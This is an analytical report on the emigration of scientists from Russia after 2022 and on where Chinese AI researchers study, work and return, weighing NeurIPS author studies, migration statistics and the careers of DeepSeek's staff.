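Estimates of the number of scientists who have left Russia since 2022 range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different people. The lowest comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains*, which used ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. More than 130,000 people at Russian institutions had an ORCID record in October 2023. The journalists found just over 600 who had moved abroad since the war began. They raised this to about 1,600 because people take up to a year to update their records. They also added 900 people whose records were harder to interpret, such as those who had deleted a Russian job or listed a new country without an employer.

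The total is usually given as "at least 2,500", which overstates its certainty, since only 600 of the moves were clearly recorded. The true number could still be higher, because even at HSE and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) only 20 to 30 percent of researchers were in the registry.

Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, used the addresses on papers in the Scopus database to measure both arrivals and departures. Russia had a net loss of about 0.8 percent of its active researchers each year from 2022 to 2024, and computer science was among the worst-hit fields. Times Higher Education's *Russian brain drain eases but emigrants still most highly cited* (2021) reported on an earlier study of the same kind, in which the net loss peaked at almost 0.9 percent in 2000, close to the wartime rate,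 and stayed near zero after 2010.

Russia employs about 340,000 researchers, so 0.8 percent a year for three years would be around 8,000 people. This conversion is crude because many employed researchers never publish in journals that Scopus covers, but it agrees with two other estimates. Orlova gives a range of 6,000 to 10,000, and the émigré scholar Dmitry Dubrovsky, quoted in Re:Russia (2024), gives 7,000 to 8,000, or 2 to 3 percent of academics. Orlova considers the loss minor for the country but not for certain laboratories at top universities, where about 30 percent of the staff have changed their affiliation.

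*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Using the OpenAlex database, Ding found that over 5,500 scholars left Russia in 2023 alone. The number had been rising since about 2020, which Ding attributes partly to people who saw the war coming. A simpler explanation for at least some of the rise is that Ding's method makes recent departures look more permanent than older ones. It counts a move as permanent if the scholar had not returned by the end of 2023, so someone who went abroad for two years in 2022 is counted, while someone who did the same in 2015 is not.

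Ding also reports that the number of scholars publishing from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. That drop includes people who stayed in Russia but published nothing in 2023, so it is not a count of emigrants. By contrast, *Представленность российской науки в журналах мирового уровня* (2025), a study of Russian authors in leading journals by Russia's HSE University, found that the number of profiles of Russian authors in one part of the Web of Science database rose from 72,323 to 96,428 over the same two years. Much of that growth was in the lowest-ranked journals, and the database had just extended its journal rankings to thousands of additional titles. Neither count reliably measures how many scientists Russia has.

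One of the most-quoted figures comes from Valentin Parmon, vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who said in May 2023 that Russia had lost 50,000 people working in science over five years. As The Moscow Times reports it, he did not say they had emigrated, and he was asking for research funding to triple. Official statistics show only about 9,000 fewer researchers in 2023 than in 2019, so he must have been using a wider definition of scientific work or counting departures without subtracting new recruits.

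The other figure, almost 70,000 a year, is for 2020. The Moscow Times' *Exodus of Russian Researchers Grew Fivefold Since 2012* (2021) reported it in April 2021, ten months before the invasion. The Academy's chief scientific secretary, Nikolai Dolgushkin, counted "scientists and highly qualified specialists" together. If they had all been researchers, Russia would have been losing a fifth of its researchers every year. Novaya Gazeta Europe found no clear account of how he arrived at the number.

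At the other extreme, official employment data show almost no loss. Litnarovych, in *Russia Faces Talent Drain as War and Repression Drive Scientists Abroad*, reports a fall of 1,800 researchers since 2021, to 338,900. The published totals give a fall of about 1,200 since 2021, and a figure near 1,800 would fit a fall since 2022. The data count filled jobs, so the total does not change if an institute loses a leading machine learning specialist and hires a new graduate. The number of researchers with advanced degrees is a better guide to experience, and www1.ru (2025) reports 89,586 in 2024, 20 percent fewer than in 2015. That decline began well before the war, though, and includes people who retired or took other work.

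Official migration records are even less useful because emigrants seldom cancel their registration at home. HSE University cites the records as showing that Russia gained 188 holders of advanced degrees through migration in 2022 and 324 in 2023, but FIIA's *The Brain drain from Russia* cites an estimate that almost 90 percent of Russians living abroad still count as residents of Russia.

Ukraine has an interest in making Russian losses look large. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Scientists Are Fleeing russia Like in the 1990s* (2025) puts the loss at about 1 percent of scientists a year and at more than 60,000 people in six years. These figures are inconsistent, since losing 1 percent of 340,000 scientists a year comes to about 20,000 over six years. The service lists nearly the same fields and destinations as Lovakov, so it may have rounded up his result and added a larger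 number from elsewhere.

Russian officials have the opposite interest. Goble (2025) notes in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years* that the Academy's president said those who left in 2022 were returning in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment cites studies that put returns among emigrants in general at 15 to 45 percent. In the survey that Mironenko describes, only 8 percent went back between the summers of 2023 and 2024. That survey missed people who had returned during the first year, so both findings could be right. Neither covers AI researchers separately.

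### Yandex, Burtsev and the conferences

Yandex, Russia's equivalent of Google, employed many of the country's AI engineers. After the invasion, its Dutch parent company, Yandex N.V., sought to separate its foreign businesses from its Russian ones. In February 2024 it agreed to sell all its Russian businesses to a group of Russian buyers for about $5.4 billion. It announced that the sale was complete that July in *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*. The parent company kept 1,300 employees and soon renamed itself Nebius.

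Nebius, a new company that rents out computing power for AI, reported that more than 1,000 of its employees were AI engineers with a long record of working together (Nebius, 2024). Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh ran the company, and several of its managers had spent a decade or more at Yandex. Nebius did not publish how many of its engineers had moved from Russia after the invasion, and some had worked abroad before the invasion or had come from companies such as Microsoft.

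Laurent (2024) reports in *Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* that 26,000 employees stayed with the Russian company, so the group that left made up about 5 percent of the combined staff. Volozh told people he had helped thousands of engineers leave the country, which would be many more than Nebius employs.

Laurent adds that the Kremlin apparently decided against nationalising Yandex outright because it feared more staff would leave. If so, this is a rare case in which the threat of departure changed how the state treated a large AI employer. However, the Kremlin still supervised the company's sale, at a very low price, to owners it could accept.

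Mikhail Burtsev is one of the best-known AI researchers to have left Russia. In Moscow, he was scientific director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and founded a neural networks laboratory at MIPT, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Mikhail Burtsev*. He signed a letter against the war and left in September 2022, the month of the mobilisation, then took one of ten three-year fellowships in London for physicists and mathematicians from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. He told Laurent that the departures had so far had little effect on the war but would have a big effect over time.

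A researcher with Burtsev's record could find a post abroad, but ten fellowships will not support many others. Orlova explains that the Western academic job market is far more competitive than in the 1990s, and that Russians also face long security checks and visa restrictions. Some scientists who left in protest have returned to Russia for these reasons. In parts of mathematics, physics and chemistry, highly qualified scientists can still expect better conditions in Russia than in the West.

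China may be another destination for researchers leaving Russia. Orlova describes lucrative Chinese contracts for Russian researchers, and Ding lists China among the main destinations. Lovakov, however, found no significant increase in moves to China after 2022. Many Russians may be working with Chinese colleagues without emigrating. Orlova reports that by 2026, 22 percent of Russian scientists' joint publications in Scopus had Chinese co-authors, a larger share than for any other country.

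Russia still produces AI research that leading conferences accept, but not much. Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, announced that it accounted for around 20 percent of Russia's papers at ten top AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 (Skoltech 2026). It reported more than 300 papers of its own, including some from 2026, which implies a national total of very roughly 1,500. NeurIPS alone accepted almost four times that many papers in 2025. The national total is not broken down by year, so it doesn't show whether Russian output fell after the invasion.

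### Why they left, and why Russia lags

Repression was one of several reasons even the earliest emigrants left. Research Professional News reported that, of 217 people from science and education who answered a survey in March and April 2022, about 11 percent had left for political reasons, another 11 percent for economic ones and 10 percent because of threats. A survey of 27 researchers in Armenia and Georgia found that the most common reason was a "difficult psychological situation", which is a very broad category.

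GitHub data from Belarus suggest that repression and the fear of war can push out developers without a call-up, which makes it harder to attribute much of the second wave of departures from Russia to conscription. Between June and November 2022, the share of Russian developers who listed a new country rose by 3.7 percentage points, compared with half a point in the comparison countries. In Belarus, which mobilised nobody, it rose by 4.6 points. Belarusians may have feared that their army would join the war. They had also lived through the suppression of mass protests in 2020 and 2021, which had already driven many skilled people out. The Belarusian data cannot separate the effects of repression from those of the fear of war.

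Russians who left to avoid conscription may stay away for less time than those who left for political reasons. In the survey that Mironenko describes, emigrants who had left to avoid the draft were among those more likely to be planning a return. Of those who had already gone back, 34 percent said they couldn't find good work abroad. A state could expect some of the people who fled a mobilisation to return once the danger passed, but those who left because they opposed the government would have less reason to come home.

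Some people left Russia to keep their jobs. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, closed its Moscow office in October 2022 and offered to move its staff abroad. An engineer who accepted may have had no quarrel with the government. Sanctions also gave researchers a professional reason to go. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Skoltech and MIPT, which, as Orlova explains, made it illegal for Americans to cooperate with them. The surest way for a researcher there to continue working with American colleagues was to resign and leave Russia. A foreign government imposed the sanctions, but it did so in response to the Russian government's war.

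Russian science had been shrinking for decades before the invasion, so departures since 2022 cannot alone explain Russia's weak position in AI. The number of researchers fell from 992,000 in 1990 to 348,000 in 2019, and the number under 30 fell from 71,000 in 2010 to 53,000 in 2021. Litnarovych cites HSE's finding that state funding for civilian science has fallen 14 percent in real terms since 2015.

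A lack of chips is probably a more immediate constraint on Russian AI than the loss of researchers. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and American export controls cut off legal supplies of advanced processors. In July 2024, by contrast, Nebius had preferential access to Nvidia's newest chips and ran a supercomputer in Finland that was among the world's 20 most powerful. Its engineers had similar training and experience to their former colleagues at Yandex, but only those abroad could buy the best hardware openly. Even if the engineers who left had all stayed, Russia would have had trouble training frontier models.

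Researchers also disagree about how much isolation has harmed Russian science. Orlova concludes that sanctions seriously damaged the humanities and social sciences but did not weaken the natural sciences or technology, partly because China supplied equipment, laboratories and access to databases. She opposes the government and supports better-targeted sanctions, so she has no reason to exaggerate the strength of Russian science. Ding, however, found that scholars who stayed in Russia published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and some areas of materials science, and blames restricted access to equipment and foreign colleagues. Ding's data end in 2023, before many of the Chinese arrangements began, which may explain part of the disagreement.

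## Where Chinese AI researchers study, work and return

China is a better test than Russia of whether authoritarian rule drives away people who could work elsewhere. Chinese researchers abroad have many good AI jobs to return to, and until recently most of them could come and go as they liked, whereas Russians who left after the invasion of Ukraine had few such jobs at home. The data on China are also better, because analysts have traced the careers of NeurIPS authors from 2019, 2022 and 2025. Among those with a first degree from China, the share working there rose from each of these years to the next, although the government had not become more liberal.

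### Three rounds of counting

MacroPolo, an American think tank, began the series with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. It recorded where each author had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. The conference accepted 21.6 percent of submissions that year, so MacroPolo treated its authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for NeurIPS 2022, which accepted 25.6 percent of submissions. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang produced the third round for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026.

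Ma and Yang kept the definitions but changed how they collected the data. MacroPolo had drawn a small random sample. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), the new study used career histories from OpenReview, the website where authors submit NeurIPS papers and describe their own careers. AI tools processed the histories, and people checked the results. The sample grew to 10,280 people, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Ma. That is 40 percent of all 25,677 authors.

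In a random sample of 675 people, a share of 29 percent has a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. With 10,280 people, the margin falls to less than one point. But a larger sample doesn't remove bias. The study needed full career histories, and some groups may fill in their profiles more carefully than others. If doctoral students in Beijing do so more often than engineers at Google, the study will overstate China's share.

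The Economist provided an independent check in early 2026 by applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers, which had almost 4,000 authors.

| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the United States | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34% | 32% |
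| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 69% | 68% |

Both studies found that more of these researchers now work in China than in the United States, and they report almost identical retention rates. They differ most on how many authors began in China. The Economist chose its papers at random, so the Carnegie Endowment's sample may well somewhat overrepresent people who studied there.

The 2022 starting point is less certain than the result. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the Carnegie Endowment's shares for that year as 27.1 percent for China and 46.4 percent for the United States, but Sheehan and Zhuang, who work at Carnegie, put them at 28 and 42 percent. China's gain is about 13 points with either set of figures, while the American loss is 12 points with the first and 8 with the second.

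### More at home, and no fewer abroad

Researchers who earned their first degree in China and worked there made up 39 percent of all authors in 2025 (0.57 × 0.69), up from 26 percent in 2022 (0.46 × 0.57).

| Year of papers | First degree from China | Retention rate | Chinese-origin authors in China, as share of all authors | Chinese-origin authors abroad, as share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
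| 2019 | 29% | 34% | 10% | 19% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% | 20% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% | 18% |

Over six years, the share of authors who had studied in China and stayed or returned there almost quadrupled, while the share who had studied there and gone abroad hardly changed.

Higher retention explains only about half of the most recent increase. If the retention rate had stayed at 57 percent after 2022, Chinese-origin authors in China would still have risen from 26 to 32 percent of the total, because many more authors had Chinese degrees. The higher rate added the other seven points.

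Shares also don't show how fast the field grew. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, there were 218 authors in 2025 for every 100 in 2022. On that scale, Chinese-origin authors in China rose from 26 to 86, and those abroad rose from 20 to 39. By this rough estimate, about twice as many top Chinese-origin researchers worked abroad in 2025 as in 2022, but three quarters of the additional Chinese-origin researchers were in China. The retention rate could therefore have risen to 69 percent without any emigrants returning.

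Retention figures include some students who have not yet decided where to work. MacroPolo counted graduate students as working where they were studying, so a doctoral student at Tsinghua who plans to leave next summer raises China's retention rate. Digital Science, a data firm cited by The Economist, found that 47 percent of China's active AI researchers were students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. *China AI Atlas*, a website that also uses OpenReview profiles, places 164 Chinese AI researchers in the doctoral class of 2015 and 1,480 in the class of 2025. It finds that those who study abroad tend to return only seven to ten years later. The latest figures could therefore overstate how many of today's students in China will stay and understate how many of those abroad will come back.

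Researchers in other countries were also moving less. MacroPolo found that 42 percent of its 2022 sample worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019. In 2019 nearly all top researchers with an Indian first degree had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth of such researchers worked in India. At least part of China's higher retention is probably due to causes not specific to China, such as the pandemic and the spread of AI jobs to more countries.

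### A net loss of 1,729 and a ratio of 30 to 1

The Carnegie Endowment reports that China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers. This is the difference between the roughly 5,900 of the 10,280 researchers who had a first degree from China and the roughly 4,170 who worked there. The loss built up over whole careers, so it is compatible with a retention rate that had just risen by 12 points.

With a retention rate of 69 percent, about 1,830 of the 5,900 were abroad. To break even, China would have needed to attract as many researchers from other countries, but by these figures it attracted only about 100. The same calculation for the United States gives about 150 American-origin researchers abroad and about 2,300 researchers from elsewhere, for a net gain of 2,145. Two thirds of the researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country, compared with about one in forty in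 China. China could keep 95 percent of its own graduates and still show a net loss if almost nobody came from other countries.

The study also found that for every 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, one with an American first degree works in China. This ratio groups researchers by where they earned their first degree, but newspapers have often misread it. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had moved from the United States to China. The summary line of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also describes the one as having made "the opposite journey". The mistake is understandable, since the Carnegie Endowment itself presents the ratio as a balance of talent flows.

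This ratio does not count returnees. A researcher who studied in Beijing, spent ten years in California and went home is not counted among Chinese-origin researchers in the United States or American-origin researchers in China. The ratio would be the same whether ten such people had returned or a thousand, as long as new arrivals replaced them. Some of the American-origin researchers in China may also be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States.

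The ratio fell to 46 to 1 in 2022, but the decline means little. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 percent of top researchers in the United States that year had studied in China. If the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one, it contained roughly 120 such people. A ratio of 46 to 1 then implies two or three American-origin researchers in China, so one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio substantially.

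The Carnegie Endowment also found that Chinese-origin researchers' share of the American workforce was four percentage points higher in 2025, which would put it at about 42 percent. The Economist's figure for the same year is 35 percent, which would be a small decline. It is therefore unclear whether the American workforce has become more dependent on people from China, though by either figure it depends on them heavily.

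### The people who went home

Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers were still at American institutions. Of these, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. Many had moved from a university to a company in the meantime, so they were able to change jobs and chose to do so within the United States.

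Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Ten people are too few to prove that the best researchers return more often, but they show that a low return rate can still bring a country some of its most important researchers.

The best known of the ten is Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, the year he founded the company. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) dates it to 2019, right after he finished his doctorate in four years instead of the usual six or so. He had interned at Google and Meta, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have taken research posts at Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang thought he would regret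 it for the rest of his life if he did not at least try to start a company. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked alongside the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Yang was about as free to choose where to work as any researcher could be, and he chose to work under an authoritarian government. He made that choice years before China limited the travel of AI workers, so it doesn't show what someone in his position would do today.

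He Kaiming, by contrast, left China for the United States. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), he studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues published the most cited research paper of the century, on a method for training very deep neural networks. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Both men could have had excellent careers in either country, and neither account mentions politics.

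The Economist found a much larger change than Sheehan and Zhuang did. Among Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. The two findings are compatible because The Economist compared two different sets of authors, and the 2025 set includes recent graduates. Of every 100 foreign-trained researchers in 2019, 12 had already returned. If the other 88 had gone home at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about nine more would have returned by 2025, for a total of 21. The 2025 figure was 28 percent, so researchers who finished their degrees after 2019 must have returned at a higher rate than earlier graduates, unless returnees have become more likely than other researchers to publish at NeurIPS.

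Returnees are still a minority of the researchers in China. The Economist found that about three fifths of Chinese-origin authors had stayed in China for graduate school, so the other two fifths may have gone abroad. If 28 percent of those came back, returnees make up about 11 percent of all Chinese-origin authors, and roughly one in six of the 68 percent who work in China. DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of them had never held a post outside China.

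But returnees may matter more than their number suggests. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a study of papers in elite chemistry, physics and life sciences journals. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists who moved to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. When a scientist in China first co-wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of that scientist's work rose about 8 percent that year and about 15 percent after three years. The comparison covered only scientists who already had co-authors outside China, so foreign contacts in general are unlikely to explain the gain. An additional returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a 17 percent improvement among scientists there who had never worked with a returnee, though good institutions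 may simply attract both returnees and talented local staff.

The gains were largest in chemistry and physics and weak in the life sciences. The study did not cover AI, but if anything similar happens in AI laboratories, China loses more than one person's work when a researcher decides not to return.

### Jobs, pay and family in China

The most obvious attraction of China is that researchers can now do leading work there. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes the change as both a push and a pull. He calls the industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot "formidable". In 2022 Google employed more of the sampled researchers than any other institution. Stan reports that by 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua held the top two places.

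Chinese universities also supply most of the newcomers. In The Economist's sample, nine of the ten universities that awarded the most authors their first degrees are in China. Tsinghua alone accounts for 4 percent of the authors, while MIT, the top American university, accounts for 1 percent. Students who can work with a leading professor in Beijing have less reason to study abroad, and those who stay in China to study rarely seem to leave for work. The Economist's figures imply that about 95 percent of the authors who stayed in China for graduate school were still there.

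Sources disagree about whether AI researchers earn more in Silicon Valley or in China. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Silicon Valley packages are frequently double or triple those at large Chinese technology firms. But AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*, which summarises a Financial Times report, cites recruiters who say that pay in China can be higher after taxes and living costs. *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Beijing headhunters who offer Silicon Valley-level pay to engineers at Meta, Google and OpenAI.

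Recruiters have an interest in making Chinese offers sound generous, and they deal mainly with people companies badly want. Both accounts may well be right, Lee's for ordinary engineers and the headhunters' for the most sought-after ones. The government also tries to bring talented people home through its Qiming Plan, which offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing.

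Young researchers who had moved back from the United States or gone back and forth told The Economist they valued the strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some thought America still had the better research environment, and others complained about long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms. On balance they preferred to be at home. Lee adds a professional reason, the "bamboo ceiling" that keeps many Asian employees out of senior posts in the United States.

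### American policies that push researchers out

The American government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States. In June 2020, President Donald Trump suspended entry for certain graduate students and researchers from China. Ma wants the government to revoke the order. Trump's second administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

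Researchers already in the country came under suspicion. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent. Sheehan and Zhuang note that prosecutors brought several prominent cases that later collapsed, and that customs officers searched some researchers' phones and laptops. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt the government had racially profiled them.

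Universities have also turned Chinese students away under political pressure. In 2025, members of Congress asked Purdue University to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China, and Purdue withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese. Deng Jiaxian, who later helped design China's nuclear weapons, earned his doctorate at Purdue.

The second Trump administration also cut research funding. Yisu Zhou, a sociologist at Duke Kunshan University near Shanghai, told Times Higher Education that the cuts had accelerated departures, and called American policy a gift to China's ambition to lead the world in science.

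Hostility can also lead a researcher to leave one American company for another without leaving the country. Low (2025), a repost of a New York Times article, describes how Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because he objected to what its executives had publicly called China. He stayed in the United States and joined Google.

The same article reports that many Chinese researchers in the United States hesitate to travel abroad because they fear officials will not let them back in. This is the visa effect that Czaika and de Haas measured. American policy may therefore have discouraged students in China from coming and kept some who had already arrived from leaving. That would help explain why 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers stayed through six years of growing hostility, while a rising share of new graduates never left China. American AI companies' large salaries would also have kept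 people in the United States.

Timing helps somewhat to separate the causes. China's retention rate rose by 23 points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. The 2019 rate rests on only about 200 people, but even a sampling error of seven points would leave most of the first increase. That increase came before the boom in Chinese AI companies that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the boom cannot have caused it. The 2020 entry order, the investigations and above all the pandemic fit the dates better. Flights between China and the United States almost stopped, and even in late 2025 there were fewer than 30 percent as many as before the pandemic. After 2022, better jobs in China probably became more important.

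American policy could still have a much larger effect. MacroPolo calculated from its 2019 sample that if the United States cancelled all Chinese students' visas and they went home, it would lose 32 percent of its top AI students and the number in China would more than triple.

### Politics as a reason to stay away

*Skilled and Mobile* (2021) is the most direct evidence on whether politics affects where AI researchers want to live. It surveyed 524 people with papers at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, both leading machine learning conferences. They most often said that professional opportunities influenced their decisions about migration, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and then personal relations. Just under half considered a country's immigration policies important.

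Politics therefore matters to many AI researchers, though less often than work does. The survey covered all nationalities, and "political climate" is a broad category that would include both dislike of Chinese censorship and dislike of American suspicion of Chinese scientists. The five most popular destinations were the United States, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. China may be missing from that list because authoritarian rule puts researchers off, but foreigners might also avoid it because of the language or the pay.

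In accounts of returning to China, political control is mostly a drawback that people accept. Lee told Times Higher Education that academics there face "a ton of unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints" and that some returnees lose their foreign collaborators. The Economist's interviewees complained about working hours, but the magazine does not mention censorship among their objections. This is weak evidence that researchers don't mind censorship, because people who live in China have good reason not to criticise its government to a foreign magazine. Those who care most about political freedom may also still be in California, and so would not have been interviewed for an article about returnees.

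*Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, Business Report's summary of a New York Times article, lists academic freedom, trust and stable institutions among the things that used to draw foreign researchers to the United States, and argues that funding cuts and suspicion of foreign scientists have weakened them. If so, political freedom may still attract people, but the difference between the United States and China has narrowed, at least for Chinese scientists. Those who expect political trouble in both countries will probably choose between them for other reasons.

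Some democracies keep a larger share of their AI graduates than China does, and others keep a smaller share. The United States and South Korea keep more, at 89 and 77 percent, but Europe keeps only 60 percent, and India kept about a fifth in 2022. European researchers have gone to the United States in large numbers without any repression at home to escape. It is therefore hard to argue that authoritarian rule is the main reason AI researchers leave. Money, leading laboratories and the English language seem to explain more of the pattern than the type of government does.

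Authoritarian rule may reduce China's pool of AI talent mainly by deterring foreigners from coming, a loss that its retention rate doesn't measure. Of the 10,280 researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample, only about 100 had come to China from elsewhere, although the government has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered them large research grants. For Chinese researchers, family, language and old classmates can outweigh political control, but most foreigners have no such ties to China. Nobody has compared China with a democracy that is equally rich and equally unfamiliar to foreigners, so the size of this loss is unknown.

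China might also have kept 80 percent of its graduates under a freer government. The 1,830 Chinese-origin researchers abroad include people who left for a better laboratory and people who did not want to raise children under the Communist Party, and the studies do not distinguish between the two groups. The data do rule out the strong prediction that a talented workforce with good foreign offers will leave in growing proportions while an authoritarian government tightens its control.

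### Researchers missing from the samples

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier AI. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies publish more openly, while many of the best American researchers work in secretive labs. These differences may make China look stronger in the sample than it is at the frontier. China's lead is larger in broader measures. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, or about 3.6 to one, compared with the Carnegie Endowment's 1.2 to one for NeurIPS authors.

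Staff lists from American laboratories fill a small part of the gap. According to a leaked list from 2025, half of the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory were from China. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but those contributors included designers, marketing staff and managers. Many people from China clearly work on American frontier models. If many of them publish little, the studies undercount Chinese-origin researchers abroad and overstate China's retention rate.

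The sample may also become less reliable. If many Chinese researchers moved to other conferences, China's share of NeurIPS authors would drop even if none of them had changed jobs. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes a dispute over NeurIPS 2026, during which one of the conference's organisers wrote on Chinese social media, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." It also reports that the share of papers with both Chinese and American authors has been falling.

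These figures describe authors at a conference in December 2025, before China introduced exit controls in 2026. Such controls would raise the retention rate by stopping some people who want to leave. A rate of 75 percent in the next round could therefore mean that China had become more attractive or that leaving had become harder. The share of foreign-trained researchers who return, 28 percent in 2025, will be a better guide to China's attractiveness because exit controls cannot force people already living abroad to come back.

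## DeepSeek's researchers and the Chinese market for their skills

DeepSeek is more open than the secretive laboratories whose staff are missing from the NeurIPS samples. One of China's leading laboratories, it grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its technical reports name the staff who worked on each model, so outsiders can look up where they studied and, in many cases, where they went next.

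By most accounts DeepSeek has treated these researchers well, although it operates under a government that is ready to coerce. Their careers suggest that competition from rival Chinese companies is at least as important a reason for this as the fear of losing them to foreign laboratories, which is the mobility argument's explanation.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. They matched each name to a profile in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and listed every institution in that profile. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added the papers for two newer models, V3.2 and V4.

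| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston also found in their update that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Their sample started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so someone who left Tsinghua for Stanford and then joined OpenAI could not appear in it. The figure is therefore not a return rate. Measuring how often people go home requires starting with researchers who are already abroad, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

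The 70.3 percent figure is surprisingly low for a company whose staff work in China. Some authors may have left, but errors in the OpenAlex catalogue probably explain much of the gap. OpenAlex can merge the records of different people who share a name, which is a common problem when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have moved back and forth between China and the United States, but College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, a newsletter article, says he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. The study also lists Wang Bingxuan and Wang Peiyi as having stayed in the United States, though both co-wrote all five DeepSeek papers. The American institutions in the authors' records include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and Pfizer.

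A merged profile credits a researcher with other people's citations as well as their employers. This weakens the study's finding that the 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Part of the difference may be real, since strong students are more likely to get a place abroad. But a false American affiliation would often bring many citations that belong to someone else.

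Other gaps could bias the results in either direction. A master's degree abroad that led to no publication may not appear in a catalogue of research. Affiliations are also missing for 85 of the 356 authors. The home-trained share would be 41 percent if none of the 85 had worked only in China, and 65 percent if all of them had. Not all the authors are researchers, either. The paper for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, names 197 people, including 30 data annotators and 17 people who worked in business or compliance.

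The records of the most important contributors also seem unstable. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who wrote every paper the Key Team. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had worked only in China, compared with 10 of 31 in 2026. Anyone who wrote all seven papers also wrote the first five, so these should be the same people, and few of them can have gained work experience abroad within a year.

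The Economist wrote that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. A 2025 study found that nearly a third of authors with known affiliations had an American one, but it covered more people than R1's 18 core contributors. It also counted affiliations, which can come from a visiting year or an internship as well as from a degree. Of the 49 authors with American ties, 31 had them for just one year.

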